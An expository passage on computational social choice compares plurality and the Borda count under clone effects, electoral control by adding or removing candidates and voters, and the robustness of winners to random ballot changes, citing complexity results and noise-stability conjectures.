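Candidates who stand next to each other on every ballot are clones. Electowiki's *Independence of clone alternatives* classes plurality as clone-negative, because a similar candidate reduces another's chances of winning, and the Borda count as clone-positive. It also describes crowding, in which adding clones of a losing candidate changes the winner to a third candidate.

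The labels leave out the condition that voters must agree on the order of the clones. If eight voters prefer B to B' and seven prefer B' to B, the Borda totals are C 29, B 22, B' 21 and A 18. C now leads the higher-scoring beer by 7 points, up from 5 before the cloning. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) gives the general calculation. If k versions replace a candidate who had s points in an election with n voters, the versions together have ks + nk(k − 1)/2 points. Each extra version adds n/2 points to their average score, or 7½ in the drinks election, while C gains 10. When a rival has both a higher score than the cloned candidate and a majority over them, some order of the clones leaves all of them with lower scores than the rival.

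To hurt A under plurality, an outsider therefore needs a newcomer whom many of A's supporters prefer to A. Helping B under the Borda count instead requires a newcomer who resembles B but whom nearly everyone considers slightly worse.

Adding one candidate can greatly change the margin between two others. Suppose there are ten candidates and 10,000 random ballots. Under plurality, a newcomer who takes half of a candidate's roughly 1,000 first places reduces that candidate's total by 500 votes, about 11 times the margin's standard deviation of 45. Under Borda, a newcomer ranked directly below a candidate on every ballot adds about 5,000 points to that candidate's margin over each of the other nine, about 12 times the standard deviation of 428. An outsider using bribery would have to completely rewrite at least 250 plurality ballots or nearly 280 Borda ballots to match these effects.

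### The sum behind a Borda margin

Write N(B, x) for the number of voters who rank B above x, and let N(B, B) be zero. B's Borda score is the sum of N(B, x) over all candidates x, so B's margin over C is

Σ [N(B, x) − N(C, x)],

where the sum also runs over all candidates, including B and C themselves. In the original drinks election, A contributes 9 − 9 = 0, B contributes 0 − 10 = −10, and C contributes 5 − 0 = 5. The total is −5, B's deficit. Each copy directly below B then contributes 15 − 10 = 5, which is why one copy produces a tie and two produce a win.

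Voters who rank both B and C above x appear in both terms and cancel out. This leaves the number of ballots that rank B above x and x above C, minus the number that rank C above x and x above B. A newcomer whom everyone ranks first, or everyone ranks last, therefore doesn't change B's margin over C. The second milk doesn't change it either, because no voter places it between beer and wine, so B stays 5 points behind however many brands of milk the host adds.

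So no newcomer can improve B's margin over C by more than the number of voters who prefer B to C. A copy placed directly below B on every ballot reaches this limit against every existing rival, because it falls between B and each rival ranked below B, and never between B and a rival ranked above B. No other newcomer can therefore help B more under the Borda count. If each rival is ranked below B by at least one voter, enough such copies will make B win, however far behind B started.

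Some rules give newcomers much less power. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, point out that if a rule elects only Condorcet winners, adding candidates can never make a losing candidate win, and removing other candidates can never make a winner lose. Such a rule elects nobody when there is no Condorcet winner. A newcomer can still stop a Condorcet winner from being elected by beating it head to head, even if the newcomer loses to someone else.

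### Why removals add up under one rule and not the other

Removing a candidate reverses the effect of adding that candidate. If adding two copies makes B win, then removing them from the five-drink election makes B lose. Removing C from the three-drink election makes B win by 9 to 6 under both rules, because the rules give the same scores when only two candidates remain.

In larger elections, the two rules differ in how removals combine. Suppose six voters rank D, E, T, R in that order, and five rank R, D, E, T. An outsider wants the target T to overtake the rival R.

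| Candidates removed | T's plurality margin over R | T's Borda margin over R |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −9 |
| D | −5 | −4 |
| E | −5 | −4 |
| D and E | +1 | +1 |

Under the Borda count, D and E each contribute −5 to T's margin, so removing either one raises the margin by 5 points, whether or not the other stays. Under plurality, removing D alone passes its six votes to E, and removing E alone changes nothing. T gains the six votes only if both are removed, so an outsider who tested the removals one at a time would conclude that neither helps.

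This makes preventing a Borda win easy to plan. The outsider picks a rival, calculates how much each possible addition or removal would improve that rival's margin over the target, and chooses the largest improvements, up to the limit on changes. The outsider then does the same for every other possible rival, including candidates who might enter. Suppose three more drinks are available and would change B's margin over C by +3, −1 and +2. An outsider who may add two of them adds the first and third, so B catches C and C no longer wins alone. If A or one of the new drinks also overtakes C, the outsider still succeeds.

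In *Controlling Elections by Replacing Candidates or Votes*, Loreggia, Narodytska and colleagues (2015) proved that destructive control by adding or removing candidates is in P for the Borda count. They attribute the contrast with plurality to the equal steps in Borda's scoring vector. When a candidate leaves a ballot, everyone below moves up a place, and equal steps make that move worth the same number of points however many others have already left.

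For plurality, Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove in *Anyone but Him* that even stopping a candidate by removing others is NP-hard. In their construction, the target leads one serious rival and many minor candidates. Each minor candidate has two supporters whose second choice is the rival, so removing that candidate gives the rival two votes. But the minor candidates also form overlapping sets, and for each set a block of voters ranks that set's members first and the target next. If the outsider removes a whole set, the block's votes go to the target. The outsider therefore has to remove many minor candidates while leaving at least one in every set, which is the NP-complete hitting set problem.

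### Adding and removing voters

A new voter adds a complete ballot without changing the others. Under any scoring rule, that ballot changes the margin between two candidates by a fixed amount. Stopping a candidate is therefore easy under both plurality and Borda, using the same method as before. The outsider picks a rival and makes the additions or removals that most improve that rival's margin over the candidate.

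Making a candidate win by adding voters is just as simple under plurality, because only voters who rank that candidate first can help, and they all help equally. To make the candidate win by removing voters, the outsider removes each leading rival's supporters until that rival has one fewer than the candidate. The total number of removals needed is the sum across these rivals.

Under the Borda count, a supporter's lower choices also matter. In the drinks election, a new BAC voter gives B two points and C none, so B gains two points on C. A new BCA voter gives B two points and C one, so B gains only one point on C. The table gives the smallest number of additions or removals that makes B the sole winner.

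| Method | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Add BAC voters | 2 | 3 |
| Add BCA voters | 2 | 6 |
| Remove voters | 2 | 6 |
| Add a milk that takes two of A's first places | 1 | never works |
| Add copies of B directly below B | never works | 2 |
| Remove a candidate | 1 | 1 |

Removing six of the fifteen voters is a large change. Each removal improves B's margin over C by at most one point, because B and C are ranked next to each other on every ballot.

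In their 2014 paper on control, Hemaspaandra and colleagues determine exactly which scoring rules make it easy to elect a target by adding voters. The result covers pure scoring rules, those whose vector for m candidates comes from inserting one number into the vector for m − 1. Plurality, Borda and Nauru's rule are all pure. The problem is in P for only four groups of rules:

- k-approval with k at most 3, which includes plurality;
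- rules that give one point to everyone except the last candidate, or except the last two;
- rules that give points only for first and second place;
- the rule (2, 1, ..., 1, 0).

For every other pure scoring rule, including the Borda count, the problem is NP-complete, so the result is a dichotomy. The problem's complexity usually depends only on which of the points are equal, not on their exact values. The exception is the last rule in the list, where replacing the 2 with a 3 makes the problem NP-complete.

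The boundary falls at 3-approval because of how many other candidates a useful new voter supports. Under 3-approval, such a voter gives a point to the target and to two other candidates, so each voter can be drawn as a line joining those two. The outsider then has to choose enough lines without attaching too many to any candidate, which is a matching problem with well-known fast solutions. Under 4-approval, each useful voter gives points to three other candidates, and choosing suitable triples is a problem of the same kind as exact cover. A Borda ballot gives points to nearly every candidate, in different amounts.

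Removing voters becomes a hard problem sooner. It is already NP-complete under 3-approval, because each ballot worth removing gives its three points to a triple of the target's rivals. For Borda, NP-hardness follows from *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (2016). Such proofs have to deal with an outsider who removes the ballots that set up the difficult contest. One of the paper's constructions adds dummy candidates who tie with the target. If the outsider removes a protected ballot, one dummy gets ahead. Removing more ballots to bring it back lifts the next dummy, and this continues until the removals exceed the limit.

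### The results side by side

The next table combines these results. "Easy" means the problem is in P, and "hard" means it is NP-hard, with no limit on the number of candidates or voters.

| Change | Plurality: make the target win | Plurality: stop the target | Borda: make the target win | Borda: stop the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add candidates | hard | hard | hard | easy |
| Remove candidates | hard | hard | hard | easy |
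| Add voters | easy | easy | hard | easy |
| Remove voters | easy | easy | hard | easy |

Under plurality, how hard it is for an outsider to control the result depends on whether they add or remove candidates or voters. Under Borda, it depends on whether they want to make a candidate win or prevent one from winning. Loreggia and colleagues find the same pattern when the outsider must replace each removed candidate or voter with a new one, as might happen with a shortlist of fixed length.

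The Borda results took longer to establish. Neveling (2021), in *A Computational Complexity Study of Various Types of Electoral Control*, counts 22 standard problems. Earlier researchers had settled only nine of these for Borda, across five papers. Neveling and Jörg Rothe settled the other thirteen, most of which involve splitting the election into preliminary rounds. All eleven constructive problems are NP-hard. Eight of the eleven destructive ones are in P under the sole-winner convention.

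*Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) finds that electing a target by adding candidates is still NP-hard when ballots list only a voter's top few candidates. It also shows that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of added candidates, so keeping that number small probably doesn't make the problem manageable.

### Why it is hard to choose the right newcomers

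Neveling and Rothe's proof for adding candidates to a Borda election uses exact cover by 3-sets, the same problem used to show that shift bribery is hard. Each triple becomes a candidate who could be added, rather than a ballot as in the shift bribery proof. The 3K items become rivals who start tied with the target. Another rival, u, starts 3K + 2 points behind the target.

The ballots give each newcomer two effects:

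1. On one ballot, the newcomer stands below the target and above the three rivals in its triple. Adding it therefore puts the target one point further ahead of those three. It has no net effect on the target's margin over the other items.
2. On three ballots, every newcomer stands below u and above the target. Each addition therefore costs the target three points of its lead over u.

For example, when K = 4, twelve rivals are level with the target and u is 14 points behind. To win alone, the target must get ahead of all twelve rivals, so each must appear in at least one chosen triple, which takes at least four newcomers. Four newcomers leave the target 2 points ahead of u, but a fifth would put it a point behind. The outsider must therefore choose exactly four triples that together contain all twelve items, which is possible only if no item appears twice. No newcomer scores enough to stop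 the target from winning alone.

The outsider in this proof may add any number of candidates, since u provides the limit. The additive formula gives the exact effect of each newcomer on each margin. It stops helping here because the outsider needs thirteen margins to be positive at once, whereas a single rival would be enough to stop the target from winning.

### Dividing the election into rounds

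Another form of control divides the voters or candidates into two groups, holds a first round in each, and sends the winners to a final in which everyone votes. In the drinks election under plurality, an outsider could put the four CBA voters in one group and the remaining eleven in the other. C wins the first group and A wins the second by 6 to 5. C then wins the final by 9 to 6, although it came last in the undivided election.

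How hard it is to plan a division of the voters can depend on how first-round ties are handled. If tied candidates are all eliminated, planning is easy under plurality, whether the outsider wants to elect a target or stop one, because each group sends at most one candidate to the final and the outsider can try every pair. If tied candidates all advance, almost any set of finalists is possible, and both aims become NP-hard. Under Borda, electing a target this way is NP-hard with either tie rule, while stopping one is easy if tied candidates are eliminated and NP-hard if they advance.

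Under plurality, deciding whether an outsider can get the result they want by dividing the candidates is NP-hard in all the standard versions. For Borda, Neveling and Rothe find two cases, both with tied candidates advancing, in which the difficulty of stopping a target this way depends on the definition of winning. The problem is NP-hard if the outsider only has to prevent a sole win, but solvable in polynomial time if the outsider also has to prevent a shared one.

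Someone drawing real electoral districts cannot separate neighbours at will. Maushagen and Rothe's *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* studies a version in which voters come in fixed groups that the outsider cannot break up. Finding a division that achieves the outsider's aim, whatever it is, is then NP-hard for every pure scoring rule that does not give all places the same points.

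Fixed groups also complicate adding and removing voters. A campaign that drives one supporter to the polling station may bring along a spouse who votes for somebody else. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) studies plurality elections in which adding or removing one voter also adds or removes that voter's associates. Even if these relationships are mutual and nobody has more than two associates, making a chosen candidate win is NP-hard, though preventing a candidate from winning remains easy. The simple methods for adding voters under plurality depend on choosing each voter separately.

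### Near-optimal plans and small elections

NP-hardness offered little protection against shift bribery because nearly optimal plans were easy to find. Several forms of control are hard even to approximate. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that, under plurality, no fast algorithm can approximate the smallest successful set of added candidates unless P = NP, whether the aim is to make a target win or to stop one from winning. The same holds for stopping a target by removing candidates. An approximation algorithm would have to find a successful plan, and in these cases finding one of any size is already NP-hard.

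Removing every rival always elects the target. Bui and colleagues count this as an approximation with a factor equal to the number of candidates. It is a poor approximation because, with 50 candidates, it might remove 49 when removing one would be enough. They also show that, if a conjecture about dense hypergraphs is true, no fast method can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of candidates.

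They do not classify the Borda count, but two of their arguments also apply to it. Removing every rival works under Borda too. Neveling and Rothe's proof puts no limit on the number of added candidates, so it shows that finding any successful set is NP-hard. This rules out an approximation for adding candidates under Borda in the same way as under plurality.

All these proofs assume a fixed list of possible newcomers. NP-hardness doesn't prevent teaming by a Borda campaign that can recruit copies of its candidate whenever it wants. The campaign can keep adding copies directly below the candidate until the candidate wins, and the number required can be calculated from the pairwise sum. This strategy is limited by the supply of willing candidates and by whether voters rank them as planned.

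The numbers of candidates and voters also affect how hard it is to change the result. With few candidates, an outsider can test every set of removals. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) covers elections with many candidates and few voters, such as a hiring committee with hundreds of applications. For plurality, preventing a candidate from winning by adding or removing others is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, and so is making a candidate win by removing others. Making a candidate win by adding others is W[1]-hard, but it can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of voters. For Borda, making a candidate win is NP-hard even with ten voters, whether the outsider adds or removes candidates. On a small committee, an outsider who wants a particular winner would therefore find Borda harder to exploit than plurality.

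Chen and colleagues also consider candidates who come in bundles. For example, a committee that rejects one applicant for a thin publication record may have to reject everyone with a thinner one. With bundles, even preventing a candidate from winning under Borda becomes NP-hard with only two voters. Removing a single candidate still changes the margin by a fixed amount, but bundles can overlap, and a shared member's effect counts only once. The outsider therefore can no longer add up the effects of the bundles.

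As with bribery, these results don't show that a typical election is hard to control. Few real contests have twelve rivals exactly level with the target. In experiments on real data, Loreggia and colleagues found that k-approval was often easy to control, although they proved the problem NP-hard. An attack can also be impossible when the problem is "easy", since a fast method for stopping a Borda candidate may only show that no allowed change would work.

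The usual assumption of perfect information is especially strong here, because it covers people who have not yet entered the race. Neveling and Rothe drop it in a version where candidates appear one at a time and the outsider must decide immediately whether to admit or remove each one. They ask whether the outsider can guarantee success however the voters rank later arrivals. For Borda, a fast method can answer this whether the outsider wants a target to win or to lose, even though electing a target is NP-hard when all the rankings are known in advance. The fast method does not make the outsider stronger, because a plan that works against every possible ranking is much rarer than one that works against a known set of ballots. When voters arrive one at a time, the same question is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers are easy to check.

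## How often do small random changes in the ballots change the winner?

In the drinks election (six ACB ballots, five BCA and four CBA), a campaign for B needs at least three one-place shifts to win the Borda count and two to win alone under plurality. These minimums assume a deliberate attack in which somebody picks exactly the right ballots. They don't measure how easily the result changes by accident, for example when voters hesitate between two similar candidates or clerks misread a ranking.

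The swap distance between two profiles is the smallest number of adjacent swaps that turns one into the other. There are 4,495 profiles at distance 3 from the drinks election. C loses the Borda count in 120 of them, the ones in which all three swaps move B past C. A loses under plurality in 1,534. The first two rows of the table treat every profile at the given distance as equally likely, and all three rows count a tie for first place as a win.

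| Change to the ballots | Plurality: A loses | Borda: C loses |
|---|---|---|
| Two random adjacent swaps | 18% | 0% |
| Three random adjacent swaps | 34% | 2.7% |
| B rises one place on three random ballots that do not already rank it first | 33% | 100% |

The last row describes a campaign that controls the direction of the change but not which ballots are changed. It always succeeds under Borda, because C is directly above B on all ten ballots in question. It succeeds under plurality only if at least two of the three ballots happen to be CBA.

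An outsider with even less control, such as someone who spreads contradictory rumours about all the candidates or tampers crudely with the counting, can disturb many ballots but can't decide who rises on which. For that outsider, the useful figure is the share of nearby profiles in which the winner changes, and the size of the smallest successful attack is of little use. In this election, random changes very rarely change the Borda winner, although consistently moving B up the ballots changes it at once.

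### The 50%-winner threshold

Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Winners*, estimated this share for 800 synthetic elections, each with 10 candidates and 100 voters. The elections came from several standard models. In one, voters choose their rankings at random. In others, they deviate slightly from one central ranking, copy earlier voters, or rank candidates by how close the candidates are to them on a line or in a space of several dimensions.

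A ballot with ten candidates contains 45 pairs of candidates, so 100 ballots can differ from the originals by at most 4,500 swaps. Boehmer and colleagues express every distance as a fraction of this maximum. A distance of 0.05 means 225 swaps, or a little over two per ballot. At 0.5, the new ballots differ from the old ones by as much as random ballots would on average.

For each election without a tie, they drew 500 random profiles at each distance from 0.05 to 1, in steps of 0.05. The 50%-winner threshold is the smallest of these distances at which the original winner wins fewer than half of the 500 profiles. A higher threshold means a more robust winner.

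Borda winners were usually more robust than plurality winners. The most common Borda threshold by far was 0.45, which means the original winner still won at least half the time at 0.40, or 18 swaps per ballot. Plurality thresholds were spread much more evenly, with small peaks at 0.10 and 0.45.

Boehmer and colleagues suggest two reasons why random swaps can change the winner under plurality. First, a strong contender with many second places may need only a few lucky swaps to take the lead. Second, the plurality winner has the most first places to lose. If the winner is first on 30 ballots and second on 15, for example, they are twice as likely to lose a vote as to gain one from a random adjacent swap. Under Borda, a candidate ranked neither first nor last on a ballot is equally likely to gain or lose a point there.

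Plurality winners are much less robust when there are more candidates. In further experiments, most plurality winners had a threshold of 0.15 or less with 20 candidates, and they were more robust with five candidates than with ten. Borda winners showed the same trend far more weakly. When 20 candidates share 100 first places, each has five on average, so leads tend to be small. A ballot with 20 candidates also has 190 pairs, so the same fraction of all possible swaps means many more swaps.

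### Does a large lead mean a safe winner?

Under plurality, the winner's lead over the runner-up predicts robustness only roughly. Elections with a lead of 10 votes had thresholds anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Leads above 25 votes always came with thresholds above 0.2, but robustness varied widely among elections with small leads. In several elections with a lead of at most four votes, a rival already won a considerable share of the profiles at distance 0.0125, which is about one swap for every two ballots. In another election, a winner who led by three votes kept winning more than half the time until distance 0.35.

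The most likely new winner may also be someone other than the runner-up. In one election, the candidate who originally finished seventh became the most probable winner at a distance of about 0.1. This candidate had a much higher Borda score than anyone else, so many ballots ranked the candidate near the top but not first.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, show that elections with the same lead can differ in how easily small changes overturn them. They compare two elections in which 50 voters rank *a* first and 49 rank *b* first, so rewriting one ballot can change the winner in either. In the first election, all of *a*'s supporters rank *b* second, and *b*'s supporters rank *a* last. A single swap of adjacent candidates by any of *a*'s 50 supporters can make *b* win. In the second, *a*'s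 supporters rank *b* last, and *b*'s supporters rank *a* second. Here *b* gains a vote only if one of *a*'s supporters moves it from last place to first, while *a* can gain a vote from any of *b*'s 49 supporters by a single swap.

The Borda lead is a better guide because it reflects the lower places. In the 2020 experiments, winners with a lead of more than 50 points were very robust. With a lead of around 20 points, the winner's chances could fall noticeably at distance 0.025, but such winners typically remained the most probable winner well beyond that distance. Leads below 10 points were not informative. Four of the Borda elections that Boehmer and colleagues examined in detail had leads of at most six points. In two of them, the original winner stopped being the most probable winner at 0.0125, the smallest distance tested, but in another, the original winner won more than half the time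 until distance 0.3.

A 50-point Borda lead is small in an election with 4,500 points in total. With 100 random ballots and ten candidates, the margin between two candidates has a standard deviation of about 43 points under Borda and 4.5 votes under plurality. A Borda lead of 50 points is thus about 1.2 standard deviations, while a plurality lead of 10 votes is 2.2. The Borda lead was still the safer of the two.

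### Counting the elections a candidate would win

A candidate's exact chance of winning at distance r is the number of profiles at that distance in which the candidate wins, divided by the total number of profiles at that distance. The total is easy to find. With three candidates, there are 1, 2, 2 and 1 rankings at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 from any given ballot, and combining these counts for fifteen ballots gives the 4,495 profiles above. The same method works for larger elections.

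The first number is the solution to a counting version of swap bribery, which involves counting the resulting elections that the target wins rather than just deciding whether it can win one. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, so a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every NP problem.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that counting successful plans is #P-hard even for plurality, where finding one is easy. Their proof uses matchings. Given n workers and n jobs, a matching of size k assigns k workers to k different jobs that they can do. Counting all matchings of size k is #P-hard, although finding one is easy.

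In the proof, every worker and job becomes a candidate with n first-place votes, as many as the target has. Two more candidates are added: b, with n + k votes, and a, with n − k. The outsider makes exactly 3k swaps. The target wins only if b drops to n votes and no one else rises above n, so each of b's k surplus votes has to pass to a worker, then to a job that worker can do, and then to a. Each chain takes three swaps and uses a worker and a job that no other chain uses. The target therefore wins in exactly as many profiles as there are matchings of size k.

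The table compares the difficulty of finding one successful plan with that of counting the successful outcomes when every swap costs the same. "Hard" means NP-hard for finding and #P-hard for counting.

| Allowed changes | Plurality: find one | Plurality: count | Borda: find one | Borda: count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any adjacent swaps | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Raising the target to make it win | easy | easy | hard | hard |
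| Lowering the target to make it lose | easy | easy | easy | hard |

When the number of shifts is small, counting the ways to make a candidate win under Borda is fixed-parameter tractable, but counting the ways to stop a candidate from winning probably isn't. With only a few upward shifts, only a few rivals matter, but any number of candidates could overtake one who is shifted down. Boehmer and colleagues know of no earlier election problem in which the destructive version, stopping a candidate from winning, is the harder one.

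Plurality is easier to analyse than Borda when there are few voters. Counting all outcomes of adjacent swaps is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters for plurality if every swap has the same price, but strong evidence suggests that it is not for Borda.

We can still estimate how fragile a result is by sampling. With 500 sampled profiles, the estimated chance of winning is off by more than 10 percentage points with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. However, r random swaps made one after another may undo each other and produce a profile fewer than r swaps from the original. Boehmer and colleagues avoid this by randomly choosing how many swaps each ballot receives, with the correct probabilities, and then drawing a ranking at exactly that distance from the ballot.

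### Grand prix seasons and parliaments

The 2022 follow-up adds noise with a simpler method, the Mallows model, which replaces each ballot with a random one. The probability of choosing a particular ballot d swaps away from the original is proportional to φᵈ, where φ lies between 0 and 1. Boehmer and colleagues rescale φ into a noise level that is easier to interpret. At level 0.2, the average number of swaps is 20 per cent of what completely random ballots would produce, or 4.5 swaps on a ballot with ten candidates. Thresholds on this scale are therefore about twice as large as in the 2020 study. On the same 800 elections, the correlation between the two methods' results is 0.99 for plurality and 0.98 for Borda.

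Boehmer and colleagues first compared five rules on new synthetic elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, in which the ballots deviate to varying degrees from one central ranking. Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins and losses, was the most robust. Borda came next, followed by Bucklin (which looks at each voter's top choice, then top two, and so on until a majority includes some candidate), the Alternative Vote and, last, plurality. When the original ballots were completely random, the average threshold was around 0.2 for plurality and the Alternative Vote and around 0.4 for the other three.

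The order can change if the electorate consists of two opposed camps. Suppose 52 voters rank ten candidates from 1 to 10 and the other 48 rank them from 10 to 1. Candidate 1 wins under both rules. Under Borda it has 468 points and candidate 2 has 464, because candidate 2 is second in the larger camp and second from last in the smaller one. Swapping the two candidates on two of the larger camp's ballots produces a tie. Under plurality, candidate 2 has no votes, and the main rival, candidate 10, is last on all 52 of the winner's ballots. In experiments with camps of about equal size, Borda, Bucklin and Copeland lost much of their robustness. Boehmer and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a result that depends on a slight difference in the size of two camps shouldn't look secure.

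They then turned to real contests, including the 38 Formula 1 seasons from 1981 to 2018, again with each race as a ballot. For parliaments and councils, each constituency is a ballot that ranks the parties by their local result, so the plurality winner is the party with the most seats. A swap here means that two parties in neighbouring places switch positions in one constituency. The data include councils in 1,317 Polish cities in 2014 and the twelve British general elections from 1974 to 2019.

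Formula 1 champions were surprisingly fragile. Their average threshold was 0.36, and eight seasons had thresholds below 0.1. The Polish councils without a tie averaged 0.78, with only seven below 0.2. Ten of the twelve British elections had thresholds of 0.9 or more. But some individual results came close to changing:

| Contest | Winner's lead | Random swaps | Chance that the winner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
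| Formula 1, 2007 | 1 point | exactly 1 | 5.6% |
| Formula 1, 2007 | 1 point | 5 on average | 22% |
| Ozorków council, 2014 | 1 seat | exactly 1 | 4.6% |
| UK general election, February 1974 | 4 seats | about 13 on average | 11.7% |

The 1994 Formula 1 season shows how an uneven scoring vector creates this fragility. First place was worth 10 points and second place 6. The champion won the title by one point, after finishing first in eight races and second in two and not placing in the other six. Of the twelve possible swaps involving the champion, eight take four points from the champion and two take two points, so any one of these ten would give the title to the runner-up. Like a typical plurality winner, the champion had many first places to lose and few chances to gain more.

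In the British election of February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. Under Borda, the Conservatives would have led by 95 points, but the threshold was only 0.07. The lead was again an imperfect guide to the threshold in these contests, with a correlation of 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in the Polish councils.

The finding that Borda is usually more robust than plurality is based on the synthetic elections. The real contests can't be used to compare the two rules, because Boehmer and colleagues analysed each one only under the rule it actually used. The high thresholds in the political elections are not evidence that plurality is robust either, because many parties stand in only some constituencies and the noise never adds a missing party to a ballot. A party that stands everywhere therefore keeps an advantage even at maximum noise.

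### The most stable rule in a large electorate

Mathematicians have approached the same question by asking which of all possible voting rules best preserves the winner. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) surveys the two-candidate version, in which every voter chooses independently and at random. Each vote then has probability ε of being replaced by a new random one. A rule's noise stability measures how often the winner stays the same.

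A rule that always elects the same candidate is perfectly stable, so the theory requires a balanced rule, one that gives every candidate the same chance of winning. A dictatorship is balanced and also very stable. If 1 per cent of votes are subject to errors, the winner between two candidates changes with a probability of 0.5 per cent under a dictatorship and 4.5 per cent under majority rule. To exclude dictatorships, the theory also requires that each voter have only a small influence on the result. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved the Majority is Stablest theorem, which states that, under these two conditions, no rule is more stable than majority rule in the limit of a large electorate.

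The Plurality is Stablest conjecture, which Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell proposed in the mid-2000s, extends the claim to three or more candidates when each voter names just one. Heilman (2022), in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, looked for a counterpart for complete rankings. Heilman considers only rules that never elect a Condorcet loser (a candidate who loses to every rival head to head). This excludes plurality, which might otherwise be the stablest rule again, since a rule for rankings can ignore everything below first place. Heilman conjectures that Borda is the stablest of the remaining rules.

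Heilman proves that the plurality conjecture implies the Borda conjecture for the same error rate. By the central limit theorem, as the number of random voters grows, the candidates' plurality totals and their Borda totals, suitably rescaled, approach the same normal distribution, in which every total has the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. If errors replace a share ε of the ballots, the correlation between the old and new totals is 1 − ε under both rules, so plurality and Borda are equally stable in the limit. Therefore, if no balanced rule with small influences can be more stable than plurality, none can be more stable than Borda, which also meets the extra condition.

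Heilman's simulations show how close the two rules are. The table gives the estimated probability that the winner changes.

| Rule | 3 candidates, 1% errors | 3 candidates, 10% errors | 4 candidates, 1% errors | 4 candidates, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 7.8% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 8.4% | 25.5% |
| Alternative Vote | 7.8% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 15.9% | 31.2% |

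Copeland comes last here, although it was the most robust rule in the swap experiments. Ties may be part of the reason, since they are common under Copeland and the swap experiments count a candidate who ties for first as a winner.

As of late October 2026, neither conjecture has been fully settled. For three candidates, the proofs so far apply only when errors replace most of the ballots. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations* (Heilman and Tarter, 2020) proved the plurality conjecture for very small positive correlations between the old and new ballots. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) extended this to correlations below 0.1, and *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (Heilman, 2026) raised the limit to 0.4. Since the correlation is 1 − ε, even the 2026 result requires errors to replace at least 60 per cent of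 the ballots. By the 2022 argument, it also implies that Borda is the stablest three-candidate rule that never elects a Condorcet loser, at the same error rates. The case that matters most to an election official, in which perhaps one ballot in a hundred is wrong, remains unproved.

The August 2026 proof works with a geometric version of the problem, in which the plane is divided into three regions, one for each candidate, that are equally probable under a normal distribution. It shows that a random point and its noisy copy fall in the same region most often when the regions are 120-degree sectors. The result does not extend to candidates with unequal chances, for whom the corresponding sectors are not the best division.

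The propeller conjecture, a related problem without this restriction, was open until OpenAI proved it in 2026. *On the Propeller Conjecture* (Heilman, 2026) simplifies that proof and shows that three such sectors are the best division even when more regions are allowed. This doesn't settle the voting conjecture, which requires every candidate to have an equal share. Heilman lists the geometric version of the voting problem as open for four or more candidates.

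### Why the type of error matters

In theory, small random errors change the winner equally often under plurality and Borda when the electorate is large and random. In the experiments, they change it less often under Borda, even when the ballots are random. The two results are compatible because the theory assumes errors that replace whole ballots, while the errors in the experiments swap neighbouring candidates on a ballot.

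For a large electorate with random ballots, the central limit argument still applies if the errors treat all candidates alike. The chance that the winner changes then depends only on how much the errors reduce the correlation between a candidate's old and new points. For a single ballot, this reduction equals the average sum of the candidates' squared changes in points, divided by twice the sum of their squared deviations from the average score.

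With ten candidates, an adjacent swap under Borda changes two candidates' scores by one point each, so the squared changes add up to 2. The squared deviations of the points 9, 8, ..., 0 from their average add up to 82.5, so the loss is 2/(2 × 82.5), or 1.2 per cent. Under plurality, only one adjacent swap in nine involves first place, so the squared changes add up to 2/9 on average. The squared deviations add up to 0.9, so the loss is (2/9)/(2 × 0.9), or 12.3 per cent.

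| Error on one ballot with ten candidates | Correlation lost: plurality | Correlation lost: Borda |
|---|---|---|
| A random ranking replaces the whole ballot | 100% | 100% |
| Two randomly chosen candidates trade places | 22% | 22% |
| Two randomly chosen neighbours trade places | 12.3% | 1.2% |

The middle row fits Heilman's remark that exchanging two randomly chosen candidates leads to an equivalent conjecture once the error rate is adjusted. The adjustment is the same for both rules. Borda gains an advantage only when the errors are local.

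Adjacent swaps change a margin by about the same amount on average under both rules, but under plurality only the swaps between first and second place have any effect, so the changes are fewer and larger than under Borda. Random swaps shift the margin in both directions and partly cancel. Borda has this advantage because many small changes cancel more completely than a few large ones. An outsider who chooses the swaps can avoid this cancellation by making them all shift the margin in the same direction.

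Plurality loses 1.5 times as much correlation as Borda with three candidates, 3 times as much with five, 10 times with ten and 37 times with twenty. This helps to explain why extra candidates weaken plurality winners so much more than Borda winners in the experiments. The effect on the winner is smaller than these ratios suggest because, at low error rates, the chance of a changed result grows only with the square root of the correlation lost. In Heilman's simulations, ten times as many errors make a changed winner about three times as likely. With ten candidates and few errors, random adjacent swaps should therefore change a plurality winner roughly three times as often as a Borda winner. An outsider who can only swap neighbouring candidates at random has a better chance of changing the winner under plurality, but one who can scramble whole ballots has about the same chance under either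 rule.

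## How much can a coordinated group of voters gain by misreporting its rankings?

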